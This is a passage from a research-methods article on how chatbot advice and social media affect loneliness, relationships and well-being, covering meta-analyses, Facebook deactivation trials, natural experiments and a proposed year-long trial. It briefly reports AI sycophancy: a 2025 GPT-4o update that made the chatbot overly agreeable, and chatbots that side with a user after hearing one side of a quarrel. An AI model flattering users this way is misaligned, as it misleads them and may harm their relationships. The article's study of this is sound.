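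Experiments provide separate evidence on the second claim, because random assignment rules out reverse causation. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI assistants reduced loneliness, and that the reduction was still present two weeks after people resumed using them. That supports the idea that AI use can increase loneliness, though few of the participants had been using it for company. In another study that Dunn worked on, described by the Association for Psychological Science, researchers randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who interacted with another student. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but nothing in the account suggests that it did worse.

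### Advice-seekers and companion users

A Japanese study of 3,533 adults addresses advice more directly, because it separated advice-seeking from six other uses of ChatGPT, including conversation, translation and programming. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) reports that, at a single point in time, people who sought more advice tended to be lonelier, which was in turn linked to lower well-being. Over the six months of the study, advice-seeking did not predict a decline in well-being through loneliness.

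According to the paper, the effects may be short-term. But the same results would appear if lonely people asked for more advice and the advice changed nothing. The advice could also be about any topic, such as a marriage or a mortgage. Programming with ChatGPT predicted a fall in well-being over the six months, and loneliness did not explain it. Seven uses were tested, however, so this result could easily be due to chance.

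The other year-long study of chatbot users concerns Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters such as friends, mentors and romantic partners. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Most of the others had left the website where the team recruited them. People who used the chatbots more intensively and people with higher well-being were less likely to take the second survey. The team adjusted for each person's estimated chance of taking it, but they concede that this cannot remove bias from differences they did not observe.

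The evidence for a lagged effect is weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest in their subtitle, where they write that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction". When they adjusted for well-being in the first survey and chatbot use in the second, chatbot use in the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later (β between −0.03 and −0.04, depending on the measure of use). In a mediation analysis, they did find a small indirect link through later chatbot use (−0.02 to −0.03).

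The link between earlier and later use shows that heavy users tend to remain heavy users over the year. The measures of later use and well-being both come from the second survey, so the link between them shows only that people who were using the chatbots more at the end of the year were also less happy then. Their unhappiness may have been the reason they were still using them.

The evidence for displacement has the same gap. In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. A man who lost his job in the eleventh month might go out less, talk to his chatbot more and feel worse, and his answers would fit the displacement explanation. Zhang and colleagues could not check whether users like him had withdrawn from other people before they turned to the chatbot, because they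 did not ask about time spent with others in the first survey.

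## Experiments in which people give up social media

Researchers can rule out reverse causation by choosing at random who gives something up. Zhao and colleagues did this with AI assistants in one trial of 625 people. Researchers who study social media have run dozens of such trials over about ten years, and they still disagree about the results.

### One average from 27 experiments

In early 2024 Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, published a meta-analysis of 27 experiments on social media and well-being. The average effect across the studies, with more precise studies given more weight, was d = 0.088 in favour of using less social media, with a 95% interval from −0.018 to 0.197. Because the interval included zero, he concluded that the experiments undermine Haidt and Twenge's claim that cutting back would improve teenagers' mental health. He also wrote in a since-deleted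 tweet that cutting back "has NO impact on mental health".

The interval does not support the tweet, because it extends to almost 0.20. By the threshold of 0.15 used earlier for chatbots, the result is undecided.

*The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (Rausch and Haidt, 2024) includes a recalculation by the analyst David Stein. Stein argues that Ferguson got three sample sizes badly wrong, gave two studies indefensible effect sizes and included two studies that broke his own rules. In one case, Ferguson entered 600 participants for a study of 297. With Stein's corrections, the average effect size rises to 0.146, with an interval from 0.048 to 0.244.

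One correction is enough to make the average statistically significant. In a laboratory study by Andrew Lepp, people spent 30 minutes on social media, studying, walking on a treadmill, or sitting alone in a room with nothing to do. Ferguson compared social media with sitting alone, which was so unpleasant that social media looked beneficial, and entered the result as −0.365. Stein replaced this with +0.27, and the average rose to 0.106 (0.002 to 0.210). But Stein's figure is the change in mood from before to after the half-hour on social media, with no comparison group. Leaving the study out would have been easier to defend, since half an hour of browsing is weak evidence about the effects of giving up social media.

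Ferguson told Rausch and Haidt that some of his sample sizes were wrong, and that he would check the effect sizes and correct them as needed. He did not change his interpretation of Lepp's study. According to Stein's earlier post, *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, Lepp sided with Stein, but Ferguson replied that he was "comfortable with my interpretation of your data".

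### Length of the break or choice of outcome

Rausch and Haidt also object to averaging such different experiments. They expect people to feel worse in the first days without social media and better after a few weeks, so averaging short and long breaks together could hide a benefit. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Thrul, Devkota and colleagues dropped seven studies that did not ask anyone to cut back and reanalysed the rest of Ferguson's data by length of break. Breaks of less than a week made mental health worse (d = −0.175), and longer ones improved it (d = 0.156).

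The statistician Matthew Jané thinks both sides used poor methods. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, Jané (2024) points out that Thrul and colleagues relied on Ferguson's faulty effect sizes and chose an arbitrary cut-off. Rausch and Haidt had earlier divided the studies at two weeks, and their estimate fell by about half when Jané changed "two weeks or more" to "more than two weeks".

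The short trials also tended to measure different things. Stein sorted Ferguson's effect sizes by both length and outcome, with these simple averages (number of studies in brackets):

| Length of break | Depression or anxiety among the outcomes | Only other aspects of well-being |
|---|---|---|
| One day | No studies | −0.18 (3) |
| About one week | +0.25 (4) | −0.21 (4) |
| Several weeks | +0.27 (7) | +0.04 (3) |

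Among the studies that measured depression or anxiety, one-week breaks worked about as well as longer ones. Much of the apparent effect of length could therefore come from differences in what the researchers asked about. The groups are also too small to show whether length matters. The four results behind the +0.25 range from −0.28 to +0.80.

### Why later reviews differ

Newer reviews still disagree. Three found a small benefit: *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025), *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025), and a preprint, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (June 2026). *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues, 2025) found no clear effect. All four use Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted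 for small samples. In the table, a positive number means people did better when they cut back.

| Review | Studies | Outcome | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles, 5,544 people; randomised trials of cutting down or abstaining | Well-being, all measures | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |
| May and colleagues | 10 trials, 1,491 people; cutting down or abstaining | Depression | 0.25 (0.10 to 0.41) |
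| June 2026 preprint | 35 studies, 7,160 people; limits lasting at least 24 hours | Depression | 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32) |
| | | Anxiety | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.34) |
| | | Well-being | 0.36 (0.10 to 0.63) |
| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 studies, 4,674 people; complete abstinence for 1–28 days | Positive emotion | 0.03 (−0.11 to 0.16) |
| | | Less negative emotion | 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.13) |
| | | Life satisfaction | 0.03 (−0.17 to 0.22) |

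Lemahieu and colleagues did not look at depression, for which the other reviews found benefits. This cannot fully explain the difference in results, because the largest effect in the preprint is on well-being. Three of the ten studies that Lemahieu and colleagues reviewed also compared people only with themselves at another time. Without those three, the average effect on positive emotion rises to 0.13, which is barely statistically significant.

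Cutting down may work better than abstaining, since people can keep the parts they find useful. May and colleagues found an effect twice as large for cutting down as for abstaining, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.36). In practice, people asked to abstain can also end up only cutting down. In one of the abstinence studies that Lemahieu and colleagues reviewed, only 13.7% of participants stayed off social media for the full week, though on average participants cut their use by 83%.

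Longer breaks were associated with larger effects on depression in the preprint, but the other three reviews found no consistent relationship between length and effect. Most of the abstinence studies lasted about a week, so Lemahieu and colleagues had little variation in length to analyze.

The reviews also cover different people. Lemahieu and colleagues excluded a trial of distressed people who believed social media was harming them, and who may have had the most to gain from giving it up. The participants in Burnell and colleagues' review were all students or adults, with an average age of 23, so even the favourable evidence does not cover the 13-year-olds at the centre of the public debate.

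### The large deactivation trials

Most of these trials are small, with an average of about 170 people per article in Burnell and colleagues' review. Two groups of economists and other social scientists have run much larger ones. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. More than 90% complied. An index of the group's well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the control group.

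Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran a similar experiment before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. At the end, all participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks.

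| Platform | Improvement in emotional state | p-value | p-value adjusted for other outcomes | Shift for the median user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.060 standard deviations | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 50th to 52.4th percentile |
| Instagram | 0.041 standard deviations | 0.016 | 0.139 | 50th to 51.6th percentile |

The Instagram result does not meet the team's preregistered standard after adjustment for the many political outcomes they also tested. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement from leaving Instagram was 0.111 among women aged 18 to 24, and leaving Facebook helped people over 35 most. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the independent academics had the final say on the analysis and the text.

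These figures estimate the effect of actually staying off the platform, not the intention-to-treat effect. Some people in the six-week group logged back in, so the team in effect divided the difference between the assigned groups by the difference in compliance. For Facebook:

effect of staying off = difference between assigned groups / difference in compliance

0.060 ≈ 0.052 / 0.871

This calculation assumes that the assignment affected people's mood only through their use of Facebook, and not, for example, through the extra $125.

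The effects are much smaller than the averages in most of the reviews. If young people gained 0.06 standard deviations instead of the 0.22 that Haidt and Rausch assumed, the share with probable depression in their calculation would fall by about a tenth, not by a third. One reason for the gap may be that each trial removed a single platform. Another is the way that meta-analyses usually weight studies when the true effect varies between them:

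weight of a study = 1 / (variance due to its sample size + variance of true effects between studies)

In their meta-analysis, Lemahieu and colleagues estimated the variance in true effects between trials at 0.05 for life satisfaction. With that value, a trial of 3,000 people gets less than twice the weight of a trial of 100. If small trials exaggerate the benefit, perhaps because journals prefer striking results, one large trial can do little to correct the average.

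The large trials also have limits. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and effects in the weeks before an election may differ from those at other times. But the trials show how misleading correlations can be. In 2018, correlations would have suggested a much larger effect than deactivation produced, and in 2020 they were wrong in no predictable direction.

### Participants know what they gave up

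Participants know that they have stopped using social media, so none of the studies in Lemahieu and colleagues' review concealed the treatment. People who have read that a "digital detox" is good for them may feel better because they expect to, or may give the answer they think the researchers want. If this expectation raised ratings by 0.10 standard deviations and the break itself raised them by 0.06, the measured effect would be 0.16, close to Burnell and colleagues' average.

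Allcott and colleagues tried to limit this problem in 2020 by having the control group deactivate for a week, so that everyone saw themselves as part of a deactivation study. Participants in both groups still knew how long their own break was. In *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier*, Walsh, Regan and colleagues (2024) hid the purpose of their experiment by recruiting students for a "Daily Habits Study". They randomly assigned the students to cut back on smartphone media, social media or water for washing, or to change nothing. The water group also put effort into something worthwhile, so comparing the media groups with it controls for the satisfaction of making that effort.

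After about eight days, the students who had cut back on smartphone media were more satisfied with life and less lonely than the water group. Those who had cut back on social media did better than the water group on only one of 14 outcomes, paying attention to the present moment, and they felt more negative emotion than students who had changed nothing. Walsh and colleagues excluded 33 students from the two media groups because their use had gone up. This departs from the intention-to-treat principle and could have made those groups look better or worse.

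Participants in a chatbot trial would probably guess what the researchers expected to find, because sycophancy has been in the news. If researchers asked Hannah to stop taking her quarrels to a chatbot, she might rate her relationship higher just because she had made an effort for it. Ibrahim and colleagues could conceal which version of a chatbot people had, but researchers can't conceal from people that they have been asked to give up advice. They could instead ask the control group to give up another use of chatbots, such as getting recipes, and describe the study as one about everyday habits. They could also check Hannah's ratings against Joel's, provided he didn't know which group she was in.

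### The first days without it

A break can feel bad at first even if it helps later. In *A week without using social media*, Stieger and Lewetz asked 152 people to give up all social media for seven days and questioned them three times a day. Craving and boredom rose, participants felt more social pressure to be online, and 59% lapsed at least once. Another one-week study, *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, found no increase in the desire to use social media. It also cites a nine-week trial in which limiting use to ten minutes a day had no effect on well-being, so a longer break does not reliably help.

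Jané found no good evidence of withdrawal in *The Effect of Social Media Reduction on Depression and Anxiety*, a meta-analysis that he updates as new trials appear. However, its published code divides by the average pre-break score instead of the standard deviation, which the formula requires, so the estimates need recalculating.

Even a clear dip in the first days could be withdrawal, or it could mean that people miss something that was good for them. Researchers can tell these apart only by questioning the same people for long enough, because withdrawal should fade, while the effect of losing something good may not.

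People who gave up AI advice would find it hardest after quarrels. Hannah asks for advice about once a week, so she may hardly notice the ban until she and Joel next argue. A two-week trial might record one argument that she handled badly on her own, and end before she got used to phoning her sister. Researchers would do better to count quarrels as well as days, and to compare the first few quarrels with later ones.

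### What people do instead

In the 2018 trial, people who left Facebook reported spending more time offline, both watching television alone and seeing friends and family. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues could check phone records for about a quarter of participants. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on apps overall, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. People who left Instagram shifted essentially all of the time they had spent on it to other apps.

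The trials measure the effect of replacing one platform with a mixture of other activities. If Instagram and TikTok were equally harmful, people who moved from one to the other would feel no better, and researchers might wrongly conclude that Instagram was harmless. In a note on Jané's page, Stephen Wild raises a related question, whether a benefit comes from using less social media or from doing more of something else.

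Whether the chatbot appears to help or harm Hannah could depend on what she would use instead. In the invented figures given earlier, the chatbot raised her satisfaction by 0.4 points compared with no advice and lowered it by 0.2 compared with a friend's advice. Suppose the same figures held for everyone in a trial. If half of those who gave up chatbots took no advice and half asked a friend, the chatbot would appear to raise average satisfaction by 0.1 points. If a quarter took no advice and the rest asked a friend, it would appear to lower it by 0.05 points. Researchers would need to ask participants after each quarrel whom they had consulted, or they could not explain why two good trials disagreed.

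### Leaving alone or together

Someone who quits Facebook while others stay may lose touch with them. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* notes that friendship groups, workplaces and volunteer organisations often expect members to be available on social media, so people who leave also miss news about their offline lives. If everyone left, those groups would have to organise differently. Rausch and Haidt therefore expect larger benefits when a whole group cuts back, and Allcott and colleagues caution that their results apply to individuals. Trials of individuals cannot support the June 2026 preprint's estimate that a short-term worldwide reduction in social media use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms.

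This problem is smaller for chatbot advice. Hannah's friends do not arrange their evenings through her chatbot, so she can stop using it without missing an invitation. A trial in which individuals stop using chatbots should therefore come closer to measuring the effect of everyone stopping. It would still miss some of that effect, because friends who had also given up chatbots might turn to her more often. Measuring that part would require a change that reaches a whole population at once.

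### A ban that nobody can check

Meta could see on which days participants used Facebook or Instagram, but nobody has such a record of when people ask AI for personal advice. A participant could ask a chatbot on her phone, on her work computer or inside a search engine. Zhao and colleagues could block websites because they banned every use of AI assistants. To check compliance with a ban on advice alone, researchers would have to read private conversations on every service a participant might use, and decide whether asking for a politer version of a message counts as advice.

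Hidden lapses would make an effect look smaller. Suppose 80% of the control group ask a chatbot for relationship advice during a trial, and 40% of the people who promised to stop also ask. If taking the advice lowers satisfaction by d = 0.20, the two groups will differ by only 0.08. To detect the effect, the trial would need about six times as many people as one in which everyone in the control group asked and nobody in the other group did. Researchers also could not correct the estimate as Allcott and colleagues did. If only 10% of those who promised to stop admitted to a lapse, the gap in use would appear to be 70 percentage points instead of 40, and the corrected effect would be 0.11 instead of 0.20.

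A ban would also take useful help away from some people. In the 2018 trial, 39% of the Facebook users recruited wanted at least $102 to leave for four weeks, and the researchers left them out of the randomised comparison. A chatbot trial with a similar price limit would exclude many of the people who value the advice most, whether because they depend on it too much or have nobody else to ask. Researchers could not reasonably hold someone with a violent partner to a promise not to seek help. They would have to allow exceptions, and the people who used them might be those the advice affected most.

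## Natural experiments with Facebook and with chatbots

A ban on chatbot advice is hard to enforce in a trial, but companies and governments sometimes have their own reasons to change who can use a technology. Researchers call such a change a natural experiment. If it affects only some people, for reasons unrelated to how they were doing, the people it doesn't affect can serve as a control group. Facebook's spread through American colleges was a natural experiment of this kind.

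### Facebook arrives on campus

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted one college after another, and students needed a college email address to join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this staggered arrival to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health. They collected the arrival dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the colleges that had access. They combined the dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health from 2000 to 2008, and built an index of poor mental health from the survey's questions on depression, anxiety, eating disorders and treatment.

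The survey did not ask whether students used Facebook, so the team compared students whose college had it with students whose college did not. This works because students joined quickly, and by September 2005 about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile.

Selective colleges got Facebook first, and their students already had worse mental health, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Difference-in-differences instead compares how much mental health changed in each group. The table uses invented shares of students with depression at two colleges.

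| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| College A, which gets Facebook in between | 25% | 30% |
| College B, which is still waiting | 20% | 22% |

effect = (30 − 25) − (22 − 20) = 3 percentage points

Comparing the colleges only after Facebook arrived would give an effect of 8 points, but College A was already 5 points worse before then. Looking only at the change at College A would give 5 points, but a 2-point rise also happened at the college without Facebook.

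The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook, depression at College A would also have risen by 2 points, to 27%. Researchers can't check this directly because College A had Facebook that year.

With many colleges and surveys, Braghieri and colleagues used a regression:

poor mental health = college's usual level + level in that survey wave + β × (Facebook available) + student's characteristics + other influences

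Their main estimate of β was 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. They calculate that an effect of this size raises the number of students with depression from 25 in 100 to about 27, and that it is 22% as large as the effect of losing a job.

### How well the estimate holds up

The team found no sign that the colleges were already diverging before Facebook arrived, and allowing for a separate steady trend in each group of colleges lowered the estimate only to 0.077. Students skipped no fewer of the sensitive questions after Facebook arrived, which suggests that they had not just become more willing to admit to problems. Their physical health, which Facebook should have affected less, worsened by an estimated 0.032 standard deviations. That estimate is compatible with no change, but its difference from the mental health estimate fell just short of statistical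 significance.

Colleges that already have Facebook make poor controls for colleges that are just getting it. If Facebook's effect grows over time, students at the colleges that got it earlier are still getting worse because of it, and subtracting their decline understates the harm. The main regression includes some of these comparisons. Four newer methods that leave them out gave estimates between 0.075 and 0.164, although the lowest was too imprecise to rule out zero.

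Dean Eckles, who has worked for Facebook, makes the most serious criticism in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). He points out that the clearest comparisons are between the first colleges to get Facebook, such as Harvard and Duke, and the last, which included many community colleges. Before Facebook existed, the gap in mental health between these groups was already about as large as the estimated effect. The estimate falls to 0.059 without the first group, and it is no longer significant if either group is excluded.

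Groups that start so far apart may not change by the same number of points. In the invented example, depression at College B rose by a tenth, from 20% to 22%. If depression at College A would also have risen by a tenth without Facebook, it would have reached 27.5%, and the effect of Facebook would be 2.5 points instead of 3. The four numbers in the table fit either assumption.

Braghieri and colleagues replied to Eckles that leaving out the first group could make the estimate too low, since those students had used Facebook longest and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles agrees that the fall from 0.085 to 0.059 could be due to chance. The team also compared students within the same college and survey, and found that those with longer access to Facebook had worse mental health. In early 2006, for example, a Harvard senior had had access for more than three semesters and a first-year student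 for only one. This comparison assumes that the usual gap between older and younger students would have stayed the same without Facebook, but it does not assume that mental health at Harvard and at a community college would have followed parallel paths. Together, the two comparisons are fairly good evidence that early Facebook did some harm, and weaker evidence of how much.

### Effects on a whole community

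When people leave Facebook for a trial, their friends stay on it. Braghieri and colleagues instead estimated the effect of Facebook's arrival on a whole campus, including the effect on students who never joined. A student without a profile might have missed parties that her classmates now arranged online, and her answers would count towards the estimate. The students also did not know they were part of an experiment, unlike participants in the trials.

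The design cannot separate the harm to users from the harm to everyone else. But if only the 15% without a profile had suffered, they would have had to get worse by 0.57 standard deviations, which the team considers implausible. The effect on severe depression, 0.07, was close to the 0.09 found when researchers paid people to leave Facebook in 2018. This similarity hints that most of the harm came from people's own use, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

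A similar comparison of whole towns or countries could detect the drop in calls to Hannah when her friends turn to chatbots. In the Facebook study, Braghieri and colleagues found no significant effect on relationships, but their estimates were imprecise. The change in the share of students reporting relationship difficulties, which was 46% at the start, could plausibly have been anywhere from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of four.

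### Five candidates for chatbot advice

No published study appears to have used a change in access to chatbots to measure their effect on people's relationships. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), a paper on measuring AI's effects on human well-being, notes that few studies of any kind examine effects on social relationships. Several events could in principle serve as natural experiments, as Facebook's arrival did.

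| Event | Who was affected | How long it lasted | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly agreeable GPT-4o update, April 2025 | People using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Three to five days | Memory and fresher data, in the same update |
| Replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5, August 2025 | ChatGPT users, though paying users got GPT-4o back | Indefinitely for non-paying users | The model's abilities as well as its tone |
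| Italy's block of ChatGPT, from 31 March 2023 | People in Italy | About a month | More people used tools to get round the block |
| Outages | Everyone using one service | Usually hours | Users could switch to another chatbot |
| School AI bans, September 2026 | Nearly 600,000 students in New York and 378,000 in Los Angeles | Planned for a school year | New limits on screen time |

The April 2025 update comes closest to a test of sycophancy, because it briefly made a chatbot more agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to make it less agreeable, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

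The update reached users everywhere at almost the same time, so there is no equivalent of the colleges still waiting for Facebook. Researchers could compare ChatGPT users with users of other chatbots, but most people did not ask for relationship advice that weekend. If 4% did, and the update lowered their satisfaction by d = 0.20, the average among all users would fall by only d = 0.008. A simple survey would need about 245,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this.

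OpenAI could do better with its own records. It could survey people who asked about a relationship that weekend and compare them with people who asked the following weekend. The previous weekend would be a worse comparison because it was Easter, when families may have quarreled for other reasons. Nobody outside the company knew that the update was coming, so the two groups should be similar. But even this would measure only the lasting effect of a few days' advice.

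Before the release, OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest. The test measured users' ratings and how much they used the chatbot, and users who had the update seemed to like it. If the company had continued the test and asked both groups about their relationships months later, it would have learned far more than anyone can learn from the release.

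**Later removals of models.** The replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 lasted much longer. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), an assessment of successive GPT models, reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users after a backlash and ended other companies' access to it in February 2026. Non-paying users therefore lost it earlier than paying users. But the people who missed GPT-4o most had a reason to start paying, so the two groups would differ in the attachment that researchers want to study.

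The published evidence is about how people reacted to the loss. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum, found that 27% of posts in the week from 7 August complained about the new model, the removal of the old one or missing conversations. At least 30% of these complaints involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend and "cried all morning". None of this shows whether users' relationships with other people improved or worsened, and distress in the first week may not last.

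Italy's block of ChatGPT offers the best control group, because people in other European countries could still use it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used difference-in-differences to compare more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the share prices of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI fell by about 9% relative to those of less exposed firms. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the block to study how developers write code, share knowledge and learn new skills.

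The block came too early to show much about relationships. ChatGPT was four months old, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had used it less for "deeply personal advice" even a year before. In Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI, loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, and no Italian could have had one for long when the block began. The developers' quick recovery suggests another problem, because people who can get round a block within days are no longer a group without chatbots.

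**Outages.** An outage is too short to change a relationship much, but it could show what people do instead of asking a chatbot. If researchers were already sending couples a daily survey when ChatGPT failed for an evening, they could compare people who quarrelled that evening with people who quarrelled the evening before, and ask both groups whom they turned to. This would help answer Anthropic's question about whom users would otherwise have asked. The surveys would have to start before the outage, since few people will remember a month later whether they phoned a sister that night.

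**School bans.** The New York and Los Angeles bans are the only restrictions on this list meant to last a school year. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York's ban covers students up to eighth grade, while high schools may use approved tools. Most other districts have no such ban and could serve as controls. Researchers could also compare the change in friendships among New York's eighth graders with the change among its ninth graders, then subtract the same difference in a district without a ban. This would remove the usual effect of starting high school, if that effect is similar in both places.

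But children can still ask a chatbot at home for advice about a falling-out. Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future* that the bans do not cover personal devices and accounts. Researchers should therefore check whether students in these districts ask chatbots for advice any less. If they do not, finding no change in their friendships would not show whether the advice has an effect.

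Screen-time rules are an equally serious problem. New York announced new ones together with its ban (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*), and Los Angeles had adopted its own earlier in the summer. If friendships improved, it would be hard to tell which policy was responsible. Parents in both cities had also campaigned for limits on AI, and they may change the rules at home too, which would violate the parallel-trends assumption. The bans are only three months old, and any study will need answers about friends and family from before September.

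### When people choose the date themselves

The closest existing study applies difference-in-differences to chatbot users, but without an outside event. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about having a Replika, a companion chatbot. They measured how each user's posts changed from the year before to the year after their first post in a Replika forum, and compared this with changes in posts by similar people who used other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI. Replika users came to write more about other people, but they also used more language associated with grief, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

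A person may start using Replika because they are having a bad month, whereas one student's bad month could not lead a college to get Facebook. Yuan and colleagues matched people on their earlier posts, but this matching cannot account for a break-up that happened just before the start date. This date is also uncertain, since someone may use Replika for months before joining a forum about it.

Developers could create the missing outside event by releasing a less agreeable model in some countries six months before others, choosing the order at random. Researchers could recruit people who already ask chatbots for relationship advice, along with their partners and some of their friends, and survey them all before the first release. The countries still waiting for the model would serve as the comparison group, as College B did.

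## A year-long trial of chatbot advice, worked through

A developer that can release a less agreeable model country by country can also assign it at random to individual users, if those users consent. The trial below does this with couples and follows them for 12 months. Another team could reasonably make different choices, as long as it made them before seeing any data.

### Three groups

The researchers recruit adults who have a partner and already ask a chatbot about relationships at least twice a month, since people who rarely ask would dilute any effect. They randomly assign the participants to three groups.

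The usual group keeps the assistant it already has. The less affirming group gets the same assistant with one change. When Hannah describes a quarrel, it still tells her that it sounds painful, but it asks how Joel might tell the story instead of saying she is right after hearing only her side. The encouraged group keeps the usual assistant, which now adds a suggestion to talk to someone the user trusts, and a monthly text message repeats the suggestion.

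The researchers compare the less affirming group with the usual group to test whether affirmation harms relationships. They compare the encouraged group with the usual group to test whether relationships suffer when people consult a chatbot instead of each other. They do not compare the less affirming group with the encouraged group, because those groups differ in two ways.

No group gets a chatbot that flatters more than the public product. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed one of their chatbots to affirm people for three weeks, but doing so for a year would be harder to justify. No group has to stop asking for advice either, because researchers could not check whether people had stopped.

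### Encouragement instead of a ban

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly assign a nudge to change behaviour and leave people free to ignore it. The largest trial of personal conversations with AI used this design in the opposite direction, to encourage AI use. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the trial had 12,365 participants, about half in each group.

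The encouraged participants did confide in AI much more. Compared with the control group, they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time with friends and family but rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group did. A survey of only whether people enjoyed the conversations would have wrongly suggested that the encouragement was good for them.

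This is stronger evidence of harm from confiding in AI than a comparison between two chatbots could be, because the control group carried on as usual. But the control group had no daily task. In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget and colleagues recognised that talking about personal matters every day might make people dwell on their problems, which a diary could also do. Kirk and colleagues found a hint of this when people who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot for four weeks ended up in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated politics with it. Also, many of the French participants may never have chosen to confide in AI, so the result may not apply to Hannah, who already does.

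In the year-long trial, researchers push existing users the other way, towards people. Not everyone will respond. Suppose 40% of the usual group take most of their relationship problems to a person first, compared with 70% of the encouraged group. If the suggestion put nobody off, it changed the behaviour of 30 people in 100. If those 30 become more satisfied by d = 0.10 and the others don't change, the two groups differ by:

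0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

The intention-to-treat result, 0.03, is the effect a developer would achieve by adding the suggestion for everyone. As in the 2020 Facebook trial, dividing this result by the difference in behaviour, 0.30, recovers the effect on the people who changed, which is 0.10. This estimate will be too high if the suggestion also reminds Hannah to be kinder to Joel. Nobody can tell which individuals changed, because 40% would have gone to a person anyway.

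Take-up can be much lower than 30%. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, only 17.1% of the patients offered a chatbot used it, so the estimated effects on users were about five times the intention-to-treat effects.

### Who answers, and how often

The researchers invite each user's partner and one close friend, and get everyone's consent before assigning anyone to a group. They tell everyone that the assistants differ in style, but they don't tell partners or friends which group the user is in. Users and partners answer a ten-minute survey every month, and friends answer one every three months.

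The primary outcome is the user's score on the four-question Couples Satisfaction Index, averaged over months 10, 11 and 12 so that one bad week counts for less. The partner's score on the same questions is the main secondary outcome, and the researchers report it separately. Other secondary outcomes include conflict and repair, contact with the friend, fear of the partner, and each person's well-being.

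Monthly surveys can show whether an effect grows or fades. They may also change the relationship, since couples who rate their happiness every month may start talking about it. But all three groups answer the same surveys, so this should not create a difference between them.

The company also logs each user's conversations about relationships, with consent, because people are bad at reporting their own use. In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, some participants gave up AI for two weeks. Two weeks after the trial ended, they reported spending less time on AI than the control group (by 0.43 standard deviations). Usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups. The records were too imprecise to prove the self-reports wrong, but people who have just tried to give something up may well overestimate how much they have changed.

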